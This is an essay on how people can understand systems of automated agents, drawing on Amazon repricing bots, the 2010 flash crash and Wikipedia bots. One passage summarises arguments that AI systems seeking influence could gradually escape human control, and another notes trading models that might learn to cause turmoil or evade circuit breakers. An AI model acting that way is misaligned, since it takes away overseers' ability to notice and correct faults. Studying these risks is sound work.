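# What people can know about systems run mostly by automated agents

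## What it means to know a system made mostly of automated agents

An automated agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The term covers both a short script that reprices a book every night and an AI agent built on a language model, which can write code, browse websites and send messages. When the actions of such programs change the conditions other programs face, the programs form a multi-agent system. Stock exchanges, online shops, Wikipedia and robotaxi fleets all contain such systems, as do some recent deployments of AI agents. Programs take most of the actions in these systems, while people own, configure or supervise the programs, or are affected by the results.

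A person's epistemic access to a system is what they can find out about it with the data, time, tools and skill available. The most demanding standard for such access is full mastery, which means knowing the system well enough to explain, predict and steer every relevant part of it. Few people have full mastery of anything large, so it matters how much they can explain, predict and steer with weaker knowledge. Even in a system with only two agents, that depends on what they want to know.

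In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen wrote on his blog about *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook that two sellers on Amazon were offering new for well over a million dollars. He tracked the prices daily and found that once a day the cheaper seller's price changed to 0.9983 times the other seller's. Some hours later, the other seller's price changed to 1.270589 times the cheaper one. Both prices rose until 18 April, when the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93. The next day the cheaper seller's price fell to $106.23 and the other's to $134.97.

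Each daily round multiplies both prices by *ab*, where *a* is the undercutting multiplier and *b* is the mark-up. Here *ab* is 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so prices rose by roughly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 days. Prices keep rising whenever *ab* > 1. Neither rule looks alarming by itself, since one keeps a seller's price just below a competitor's and the other adds a margin.

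### Four things that "understanding" can mean

People may claim to understand a case like this when they can describe what happened, explain why it happened, predict what comes next, or tell which intervention will work, but these are separate abilities. A shopper who took a screenshot every morning could describe the whole episode without being able to explain it. Someone who noticed only that each day's price was 1.268 times the last could forecast the next day's price closely without knowing that two programs were involved. But that person would have predicted a price of about $30 million for 19 April, when the actual price was $134.97.

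Eisen could explain the climb with the two ratios, but he couldn't use them to predict when it would stop (presumably a person noticed and stepped in). The ratios also didn't explain why one seller would want to charge more than a competitor for the same book. Eisen could only guess that this seller had no copy and planned to buy the cheaper one if an order came in.

Knowing how to intervene is another kind of knowledge. Amazon could have ended the episode with a price ceiling without knowing either rule. Resetting a price by hand is less reliable because it leaves both rules in place. The final prices were $106.23 and $134.97, a ratio of 1.27, so one program was still applying the multiplier it had applied at $23 million. If the other had resumed its old rule, the climb would have started again. Finding a lasting repair does require an explanation of the climb, because the repair has to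 bring *ab* below one, for instance by setting the lower price at less than 0.787 times the higher one.

### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque to people who cannot know the steps that produced an outcome. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three kinds of opacity. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret on purpose. Other algorithms are open to inspection, but most people cannot read code. And some machine-learning systems are obscure even to specialists with full access, because they process so many variables at once, in ways that do not match the steps of human reasoning. The remedies differ. Disclosure or a confidential audit can address secrecy, and education or hired expertise can address missing skill, but none of these does much about the third kind.

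The booksellers' rules were opaque only because they were secret, and Eisen got around that by dividing one public price by another. Larger systems usually combine different kinds of opacity. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review that proposes studying machines somewhat as biologists study animals, observes that industrial secrecy often leaves only inputs and outputs open to the public. It adds that the code that specifies and trains a model can be simple while the trained model is a black box even to the scientists who made it.

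The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more general definition. His 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* used the single term "epistemically opaque", and *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) distinguished opacity from essential opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time *t* if X does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

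Both definitions are relative to a knower, and the weaker one is also relative to a time. A burst of trading may be opaque to a dealer at noon and much less so to an investigator who has had the order records for three months. A process may also be essentially opaque to a human but not to a program. Knowers can also differ over what counts as "relevant", as when one mathematician treats a step in a proof as part of the justification and another skips it as trivial. Humphreys allows that new mathematics can remove opacity. If someone finds an exact solution to equations that previously only a computer could work through, people can see how the model leads to the result. The condition *ab* > 1 is a small example, because it makes it unnecessary to follow 52 rounds of repricing.

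Other philosophers dispute the definition. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that it is too narrow to capture what makes simulations opaque. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that Humphreys, Burrell and others trace opacity to some limitation of the knower, such as missing skill or the kind of being the knower is. On Alvarado's view, some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the knower's limitations. If that is right, better training would not help an overseer in some cases.

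Each of these accounts can apply to a single program. Interaction between agents adds a difficulty that remains even when somebody understands every agent. In the bookshop case, each rule fits in a line, and the runaway results from the two rules interacting. More generally, *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a survey of groups in which people and machines influence one another, says that network effects and nonlinear processes produce collective outcomes that one cannot necessarily deduce from individual preferences and behaviour. The survey adds that even simple "dumb" agents can produce unintended and undesirable outcomes when they are numerous and depend on each other.

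Humphreys writes about agent-based models, which are simulations that give many simulated individuals simple rules and let them interact. He says that large-scale patterns commonly appear in these models only when somebody runs them. The observer then needs new concepts to describe the patterns, and people cannot follow the steps from the rules to the result. He uses an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a huge amount of tape, and its owner would still have to work out where in the tape to find turbulence or temperature. Similarly, a complete log of what every agent did may contain everything that happened without being a description anyone can use.

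Rahwan and colleagues describe two further complications. Agents can change the environment they respond to, which makes earlier analyses of their behavior out of date. Agents also adapt to other agents. Some people build inputs that fool an AI system, its developers respond, and the result can resemble predator-prey dynamics, which are hard to understand by studying one machine in isolation.

### Asymmetric perception

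Agents and people in the same environment sense, read and respond to different things. This difference, called asymmetric perception, has several components that can occur separately.

Speed is the most familiar obstacle. Rahwan and colleagues note that trading algorithms in financial markets can respond to events and to each other before any human trader can. A person watching such a market sees the outcome of exchanges that are already over. This delay is sometimes harmless, because the person can study a recording later, but only another program can intervene while an episode is under way.

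Volume is a separate problem from speed, because even a slow process can produce too much to read. The essay *Multi-Agent Systems*, which surveys research on groups that mix people and computer agents, says computers are vastly better than people at accessing and summarising large amounts of data. A supervisor with full access to ten thousand messages still reads only a sample.

Automated agents also get and exchange information through channels that even a quick, diligent observer may not be watching. A driverless car acts on input from its sensors and object-detection software, and a pedestrian beside it can't see that input. Programs exchange data through interfaces that people rarely look at, and Rahwan and colleagues cite experiments in which communicating machines developed new languages.

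The last component is shared context, which consists of the instructions, data and earlier messages that agents have in common and use to interpret each other's output. Copies of one program start with a great deal in common. Rahwan and colleagues note that a software update could spread a change in one driverless car's behaviour to millions of others at once, and that machines can communicate globally in an instant, which no animal group can do. They also note that flocks and shoals can detect features of their surroundings that no single member detects. If groups of programs do the same, questioning any one agent will not reveal what the group responded to.

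Automated agents can also lack information that people have. *Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a driver-assistance program that detects a traffic jam but cannot tell whether the driver still plans to stop at the pharmacy, and so cannot tell whether a warning would be helpful or annoying. The essay also says that computer agents in open settings have only partial information about the others around them. The repricing programs on Amazon each reacted to a competitor's price every day, but it was a biologist who recognized that nobody would pay $23 million for a textbook about flies.

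### Three substitutes for full mastery

One response to these problems is monitoring, which means collecting signals from a running system and checking them against stated expectations. An alarm on any textbook priced above $1,000 would have caught the runaway bookshop price within about ten days of a $100 start, and whoever set the alarm would not have needed to know that repricing programs existed. Monitoring requires little knowledge of the system, and a program can do it as fast as the agents act. But somebody must have thought of the expectation beforehand, and the signal must keep tracking what people care about. Engineers have a strict standard for whether the signals are enough. They call a system observable if measurements of it determine its whole internal state.

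Attentiveness is sustained, skilled engagement with a system, which lets a person notice what matters without a complete model of it or a list of alarms. The phrase "arts of attentiveness" comes from research on how people live with animals, plants, fungi and microbes. *Multispecies Studies* (van Dooren, Kirksey and Münster, 2016) defines attentiveness as both getting to know another being in its particularity, through steady observation, and learning how to respond to it better. In one of its examples, two researchers set up a laboratory in a Manhattan apartment and lived there with six cats. They could watch daily interactions that they would never have seen in a formal laboratory, and the cats' behaviour helped determine which questions were worth asking. Anecdotes are useful in this work because a single odd event can reveal an individual difference or an improvisation that an average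 conceals.

How much of this carries over to software is uncertain. Van Dooren and colleagues note that scholars have begun applying the approach to artificial intelligences, stones and weather systems, but leave open how useful it will be there. The observing half seems to transfer most easily. Agents leave traces, such as edits, orders, messages and log entries, and a person who reads them every day learns what is normal. Researchers on Wikipedia have made this a method, called trace ethnography. The responding half concerns mutual flourishing, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a script that multiplies by 1.27. Intimate knowledge of six cats also does not obviously extend to thousands of agents that exist for an afternoon. Van Dooren and colleagues also hold that nobody can step outside the action to gain universal knowledge, and that people must act anyway. That premise does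 fit the subject well, since traders and site administrators are in that position every day.

Rahwan and colleagues share the interest in watching behaviour and go about it quite differently. Their complaint is that the scientists who study machines are mostly the ones who built them. Such scientists check whether a system does its intended job, and they seldom have training in experimental method or in the study of groups. The review therefore takes over the questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. Put to a repricing program, they would run as follows:

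- What mechanism produces the behaviour? Here it is a multiplier applied to a competitor's price.
- How did this program acquire it? Somebody may have typed the number in, or a learning algorithm may have arrived at it from sales data.
- What function does it serve for the people who use it, so that they keep it running?
- What is its evolutionary history? Rivals copy successful strategies, and old design choices persist in new software.

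Researchers can ask these questions of a single machine, a collection of machines, or a mixed system of machines and people. A study of one machine can compare its behaviour across conditions, and a study of several can compare how they behave in the same condition. Rahwan and colleagues recommend randomised experiments, inference from observational data and statistics on whole populations, whereas van Dooren and colleagues distrust generalisation and abstraction. The two approaches are probably complementary. Somebody immersed in one system is well placed to notice something strange, and an experiment can then show whether it happens regularly and under what conditions.

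A partial model accurately describes some chosen features of a system and omits the rest. The economist Friedrich Hayek defended such models in *The theory of complex phenomena*, an essay he finished in 1961 and published in 1964. A journal's introduction to its reprint of the essay contrasts his position with that of the philosopher Karl Popper, who judged theories by how readily observation could refute them. Popper considered a circular orbit a better first hypothesis than an elliptical one because fewer measurements are enough to refute it. Hayek thought that preferring easily refuted theories sacrifices too much insight when the phenomena are complex. He argued that researchers studying such phenomena should accept more complicated theories and forecast patterns instead of particular events.

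A pattern prediction is a forecast of the kind of behaviour to expect. The introduction compares it with chaos theory, which began with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Lorenz found systems of equations in which two nearly identical starting points end up far apart. No one can forecast the particular state of such a system far ahead, but a theorist can still work out which settings make it chaotic. The runaway condition *ab* > 1 is also a pattern prediction. It applies to every pair of sellers with fixed multipliers, but it doesn't predict when somebody will intervene.

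Hayek regarded pattern predictions as testable and open to refutation, according to Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science*, which also quotes his view that science in such fields can offer an explanation "merely of the appearance of certain patterns or orders". For example, a runaway price rise between two sellers whose multipliers had a product below one would refute the bookshop model. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, distinguishes two reasons why such predictions may be weak. The data needed to fill in the model may be out of reach, or the model may be so underspecified that even complete data would not yield a full explanation. Missing data may be less of a problem for systems of software agents than for national economies, at least for whoever owns the logs, because programs can log nearly everything they do. Underspecified models are as much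 of a problem for these systems as for economies.

Hayek also argued that an observer would learn little from statistics on a population of computers unless the observer had the code they were running. Rahwan and colleagues warn that even the source code can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. These claims are compatible because code suggests which hypotheses are worth testing, as the two multipliers would have done for Eisen, but only observation of the running system shows what those hypotheses left out.

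### What is at stake

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that people could gradually lose control of their societies because they can no longer follow what the systems around them are doing. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, so institutions come to rely on proxies, such as reported crime in place of crime or profit in place of value to customers. When these proxies drift away from what people wanted, people at first notice and fix them. As the systems grow more complex, fixing the proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, and automated systems take over that work too, again guided by something measurable. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano adds that suppressing systems that seek influence for themselves requires some epistemic advantage over them, and that leaders might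 one day give orders and find that institutions ignore them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation, and that this pressure weakens as AI takes over the work.

However, people have lived for centuries with economies and institutions that nobody fully understands. Hayek argued in his Nobel lecture that quantitative data are necessarily limited in economics and other studies of essentially complex phenomena, but he did not conclude that markets were out of control. Christiano grants that the early stages of his story would look much like corporate lobbying, or like the ordinary difficulty of getting an employee to act in an employer's interest. Humphreys gives the best reason to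 doubt that the comparison settles the matter. He accepts the parallel with modern science, where groups divide the work and no one person understands all of it, but he thinks the sources of opacity in computation are very different. When people divide a task, somebody usually understands each part and can answer questions about it. In most simulations, he writes, no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the process. The example of the economy is therefore a good answer to anyone who insists on full mastery, but a weaker one to Christiano, whose story depends on whether enough people remain who can notice a fault and correct it.

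## The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a sudden fall and recovery in US share prices. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news about the companies or the economy accounted for either movement. Regulators could demand trading records from every exchange and question the firms involved, so they were much better placed to find out what had happened than most people ever are with a system of automated agents. They still took almost five months to publish an explanation, parts of which remain in dispute.

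### What happened that afternoon

Two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were central to the crash. The E-mini is a futures contract that trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), and SPY is a fund whose shares trade on the stock exchanges. When their prices diverge, traders buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, so a fall in one market spreads to the other.

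The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares. Their staffs published a joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), on 30 September. Worries about European government debt had unsettled the markets since the morning of 6 May, and buyers of the E-mini were withdrawing. Gregg Berman, who led the SEC's investigation, gave figures for this withdrawal in his speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), two weeks after the report. He said standing orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, and only 15,000 were left by 2:40 p.m. Eastern time.

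At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The algorithm that placed the orders was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding large positions for long. These firms soon began selling what they had bought, often to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

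This trading mattered because the selling algorithm responded to volume. Suppose it sells *S* contracts in one minute, intermediaries resell each of them *k* times, and unrelated trading adds *B* contracts. The next minute's target is 0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *k*)*S*). With no reselling, sales settle at about a tenth of *B*. With five resales per contract they settle at about a fifth, and above roughly ten they grow without limit. These values of *k* are hypothetical, but they show how intermediaries could speed up the selling without adding any lasting buyers.

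By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in about four minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to climb, although the algorithm was still selling.

Many individual shares were still falling. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Some of the strangest prices came from stub quotes, which dealers post at absurd prices to meet a formal duty to quote, without expecting anyone to accept them. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back at its earlier level.

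### Why the explanation took almost five months

Twelve days after the crash, the CFTC and SEC published a first report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It described the large seller without naming it and listed working hypotheses, such as differences between the exchanges' rules for slowing trade, but offered no firm explanation. The regulators' staffs were dealing with thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points, and had no standard or fully automated way of collecting the data.

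All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, and the CFTC assembled its data within a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases. A dedicated SEC team began collecting those records in June and did not have them in a single database until mid-August. Thomases adds in a trade-press column, *A Step in the Right Direction*, that some of the records were inaccurate or inaccessible.

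Matching a trade to the prices on offer at that moment was also hard, and people who knew the systems warned Berman's team that a reconstruction to the millisecond was "just not possible". The team mostly worked minute by minute, which Berman thought sufficient for studying liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price much. But this hides a great deal of activity within each minute. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) measured how quickly orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange's computers in New Jersey responded to price changes in Chicago. The delay that day was seven or eight milliseconds, so about 8,000 such responses could follow one another in a minute.

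Cancelled orders left another gap, because a record of completed trades omits them even though they can influence other traders before they are withdrawn. The SEC staff wanted to see every order on every venue, who sent it, and what happened to it, but nobody held comprehensive data of this kind for the share markets.

Investigators had to ask traders for their reasons, because even complete order data would not have shown them. Teams of twenty or more SEC staff spent the summer holding interviews with trading firms and exchanges, sometimes three or four a day. Firms said they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast and they were hitting limits on risk, losses or system capacity. The staff had expected to hear about the exchanges' differing rules. Many firms could not tell whether the prices they saw were real or a data fault. They could not trade on faulty data, and they did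 not necessarily want to trade if the prices were real.

Trading in Procter & Gamble shares shows the extent of this uncertainty. The shares were down 23 per cent one minute and 36 per cent the next, and Berman noted that buyers across the whole market had not put up about $25 million for them at the first discount. Automated agents had an advantage in speed that afternoon, but many of the firms running them knew no more than the public about what was happening.

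### Rival explanations

In the official account, a large and badly designed sell order met a market that was already short of buyers. One objection is that the order was too small. The exchange's owner, CME Group, told the Senate banking committee that month that its markets had functioned properly and that 5.7 million of these contracts had changed hands that day. The order's 75,000 contracts were about 1.3 per cent of that. But trading volume is a poor measure of how many contracts traders are willing to hold. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the combined net holdings of all the intermediaries it studied never exceeded 6,000 contracts. Other buyers had to take the rest, and they wanted a much lower price.

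Kirilenko and colleagues used an unusually detailed CFTC record that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They identified accounts that traded often without building up large positions on three ordinary days, 3 to 5 May, and followed the same accounts through the crash. The most active group, which they called High Frequency Traders, tended to buy just before prices rose. When the group bought more than it sold in a given second, prices were higher in the following second and stayed higher for the next twenty. This is probably because these traders react slightly faster than others and take offers at old prices before slower traders can withdraw them.

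The statistical link between the high-frequency firms' trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, whereas the slower intermediaries, whom the paper calls Market Makers, changed their behaviour. Anyone monitoring the high-frequency firms for unusual conduct might therefore have found none, even though their usual conduct was part of what went wrong. Kirilenko and colleagues wrote in a 2014 draft that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else.

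This paper's agreement with the official report is weaker support than it looks, because the report drew part of its E-mini account from the paper's first version and the researchers had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, blamed the high-frequency firms. Financial Planning's *Data Firm Blames High-Frequency Traders for Flash Crash* reports Nanex's argument that Waddell & Reed's trades did not occur near the point where the crash began. Nanex also held that Waddell & Reed never submitted orders that would trade at once and only waited for buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who obtained Waddell & Reed's own trading data and found that half the orders were limit orders, which name a worst acceptable price, and half were market orders, which accept any available price.

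Berman conceded much of the point about timing. He said that the individual sales did not coincide with all the price moves, but that the order changed how other participants behaved and the effect took minutes to spread. That is plausible, given what the firms did with the contracts they bought. It is also harder to refute than a claim that each sale pushed the price down, because an effect delayed by several minutes fits many different sequences of trades.

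*Quote stuffing not to blame for flash crash, Berman insists* reports that Berman also rejected the theory of quote stuffing, in which firms overload an exchange by flooding it with orders and cancelling them almost at once. Another complaint concerned whose program did the selling. The aiCIO magazine article *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade* attributed the algorithm to the fund company's broker, Barclays Capital. This matters for deciding who was responsible but changes little about how the selling affected the market.

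In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply and demand. They alleged that his program typically placed 600 contracts for sale at each of four price levels, starting at the fourth-best price on offer, and that this contributed to the crash. An expert for the government argued that imbalances between buy and sell orders waiting at prices away from the best ones affect later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but a plea to spoofing doesn't establish what caused the crash.

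Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim on 34 days of E-mini data, comparing the imbalance between selling and buying orders in one five-second interval with the price change in the next. Selling orders exceeded buying orders by an unusually large amount before the crash, at the depths where Sarao was said to operate. But an additional 2,400 contracts at those depths were associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), while the market fell about 500 basis points. The small effect was statistically significant only when the sample included 6 May, as one would expect if Sarao happened to be active on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

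An average over 34 days could still miss an effect that occurs only when almost no buyers are left. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that some algorithms may have been searching for signals deep in the order list, and that nobody can rule this out afterwards. They think Sarao is very unlikely to have caused the crash and find the official account consistent with the data. To support that account, they built a partial model with two high-frequency traders and a third agent representing everyone else. In this model, the chance of a crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who consume liquidity to slower traders who buy and sell for other reasons.

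Some of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a cause. A market close to collapse might have crashed without Waddell & Reed's order, or without Sarao's, and Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that any of millions of actions that day could have triggered the crash. The rest is about evidence, and more data may not settle it, because no one can rerun the afternoon with one trader removed, and outside researchers do not have the specifications of the algorithms that were running.

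### Price jumps that last less than a second

The fall in the E-mini lasted long enough for people to notice it and sometimes to act. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share price records from 2006 to 2011 for moves too fast for people to do either. They counted cases in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about fourteen per trading day. For comparison, they cited an estimate that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice a threat to the king.

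The shortest events were more common than the frequency of longer ones would suggest, and their sizes followed a different statistical pattern. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a transition to a regime in which only machines interact. In their model, the jumps occur when many algorithms share few strategies and so tend to act alike.

Such jumps were common, but the counts do not show that crowds of algorithms produced them. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), examined similar events in four volatile months and placed much of the blame on market rules. They pointed to intermarket sweep orders, which let a trader take offers on one exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. One large order of this kind can push a price through ten levels in milliseconds without a crowd of competing algorithms. Johnson and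 colleagues also reported that the jumps became more frequent around the financial crisis of 2008, but this correlation may reflect only that prices were volatile. Johnson's co-authors included Eric Hunsader, the founder of Nanex, so the study is not fully independent of that company's case against high-frequency trading.

### Stopping a market without knowing what is wrong

The CME's safeguard was a rule that people set in advance and a program applied. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and start a cascade. The CME's system checked whether the next stop-loss orders would move the price outside a fixed range (six index points either way for the E-mini). If so, it paused trades for five seconds, during which traders could still place, change or cancel orders. It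 then set a new starting price by auction, as at the start of a trading day.

The safeguard did not depend on knowledge of Waddell & Reed, Sarao or the high-frequency firms. The engineers did need a partial model of the market, in which stop-loss orders can cascade and new buyers may arrive if given a moment. The safeguard had already worked several times in the E-mini, including during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008. In 2010 the price stopped falling within seconds, almost five months before the regulators explained the fall.

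The pause may have helped the market recover without being enough by itself. The official account credits it with the recovery, which fits the timing, but Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that the usual response of SPY orders to Chicago prices disappeared for about eight minutes after the pause, and that the gaps between the two prices were widest during the recovery. They also found that, from about the start of the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the public feed later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labelling those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary, and most of the firms had told Berman that they used the exchanges' private feeds instead.

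A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or restricts trading when prices move beyond a set limit. In May 2010 US exchanges had few circuit breakers for individual shares, and these were poorly coordinated. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other venues continued, and many firms paused their own trading at different times. Within months the SEC approved a trial rule that stopped trading in a share everywhere when its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. The rule first covered companies in the S&P 500 and later about a thousand large companies and some funds. The present system, called limit up-limit down, forbids trades outside a price band around the recent average and halts trading in a share if its price stays at the edge of the band.

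Berman described such bands as a treatment for the symptom and not necessarily the cause. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but they may still choose not to buy. A price limit applies whether a faulty algorithm or genuine bad news moved the price. Halts can also create difficulties for traders who need several prices at once. On 24 August 2015 shares fell sharply at the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities. Many of these securities were funds, and dealers could not easily work out a fund's value while trading was halted in shares it held.

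A limit also works only on the quantity its designers chose to monitor. For most of the afternoon of 6 May, buy orders near the current E-mini price remained plentiful and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed small, both common signs of a healthy market. The collapse was in orders further from the current price, and the public feed showed only ten price steps in each direction. An alarm based on total buy orders would have given warning several minutes earlier if someone with access to the full list of orders had been watching it.

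### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a complete record of share trading on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. Berman told his audience that with such a record he could have given his speech a few months sooner. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 (SEC 2012). It requires exchanges to build a Consolidated Audit Trail that tracks every order across all markets, from placement through any change or cancellation to execution. According to the SEC's summary of the rule, firms must synchronise their clocks and record times to the millisecond or finer. These requirements address the split records, mismatched clocks and missing cancellations that delayed the investigation.

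Firms did not begin reporting to the system until 2020, eight years after the rule. The system has since met resistance over privacy and cost. In February 2025 the SEC exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 arrangement for dividing the system's costs between exchanges and brokers.

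The audit trail also covers only US shares and options, according to an analyst quoted by Markets Media, so it leaves out the E-mini futures market, where the crash began. Investigators of a similar event would have a much better record of how the trouble spread through the share market, but they would still have to match it with futures data held elsewhere.

Order records also don't contain the reasons for trades, which Berman's staff learned by interviewing people. Reasons are harder to obtain when an AI agent makes a trade that no person chose. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act without human approval and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms track what their agents do, restrict what the agents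 can access and decide where a person must approve an action.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee was more concerned with the market as a whole. Its April 2025 report, *Financial Stability in Focus*, warned that firms relying on similar models might take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also considered programs that learn to keep prices high without being told to, and trading models that learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Circuit breakers would have more difficulty with this last possibility than with the events of 2010, because a model trained on market data could learn the limits on price movements and trade right up to them. Waddell & Reed's algorithm did not take those limits into account.

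## Wikipedia's bots and the fights that were mostly routine work

The investigators of the flash crash spent months assembling a record of what traders had done. Wikipedia keeps such a record automatically, and anyone can read it. The site stores each version of each page with the account that saved it, the time, and usually an edit summary (a short note on the purpose of the edit). In 2017 two research teams used these records to study the programs that edit Wikipedia. One team concluded that the programs had been undoing each other's work in conflicts that sometimes lasted years, while the other concluded that nearly all of this activity was routine maintenance.

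A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia from its own account. Bots undo vandalism, check spelling, repair links and greet newcomers. The anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found in *When the Levee Breaks* that damaging edits took almost twice as long to undo during these outages.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how people supervise bots. On English Wikipedia, an operator who wants a bot to edit articles must first describe its task to the Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee. The bot has to leave informative edit summaries, and its operator has to respond to complaints. Any administrator can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task. Many other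 language editions have similar rules.

### Counting reverts

A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing the edits made since. Reverts between people often indicate disagreement, and researchers have long used them to find edit wars. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) applied the same measure to bots. They took every edit in 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch in 2001 until 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. For each version of an article they computed a hash, a short code that is the same for identical text. When a new version's hash matched an older version's, they recorded that whoever saved the new version had reverted whoever made the first edit after the older one. They identified 1,549 bots and linked each one to its owner.

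Over the period, each bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times, compared with an average of 3 for human editors. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart and sometimes continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because individual editors ran them and had no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

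Bots edit far more than people, so the difference between 105 and 3 does not show that bots were in conflict more often. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed this out, and found that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), described 105 as three times the human rate, but it is 35 times the human count, and the bots' rate per edit was lower.

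They also found that pairs of bots took turns more than pairs of people did. If two editors have reverted each other *n* times, their reciprocity is the number of times the reverting side changes, divided by *n* − 1. Six reverts that alternate give 5/5, or 1, and six by the same editor give 0. The calculation pools reverts from every article on which the two met, so two bots can have high reciprocity without ever going back and forth on any one article.

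### Xqbot, DarknessBot and a dash

Tsvetkova and her co-authors had mentioned two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, to journalists as an example of conflict. Geiger and Halfaker traced one of the bots' encounters, which began with the punctuation in a title.

When somebody renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that only sends the reader to the new title. In July 2008 an editor replaced the hyphen in "Japan-United States relations" with a longer dash, so the hyphenated page became a redirect. In February 2009 a second editor put spaces around the dash, so the hyphenated page now led to another redirect, which led to the article. Wikipedians call this a double redirect, and several bots look for them and remove the extra step. Xqbot fixed this one within five hours. Seven months later a third editor removed the spaces, citing the site's style manual, and DarknessBot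 fixed the resulting double redirect.

| Date | Article title after renaming | Where the hyphenated page then pointed | Who pointed it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Dash without spaces | Dash without spaces | Human editor |
| February 2009 | Dash with spaces | Dash with spaces | Xqbot |
| September 2009 | Dash without spaces | Dash without spaces | DarknessBot |

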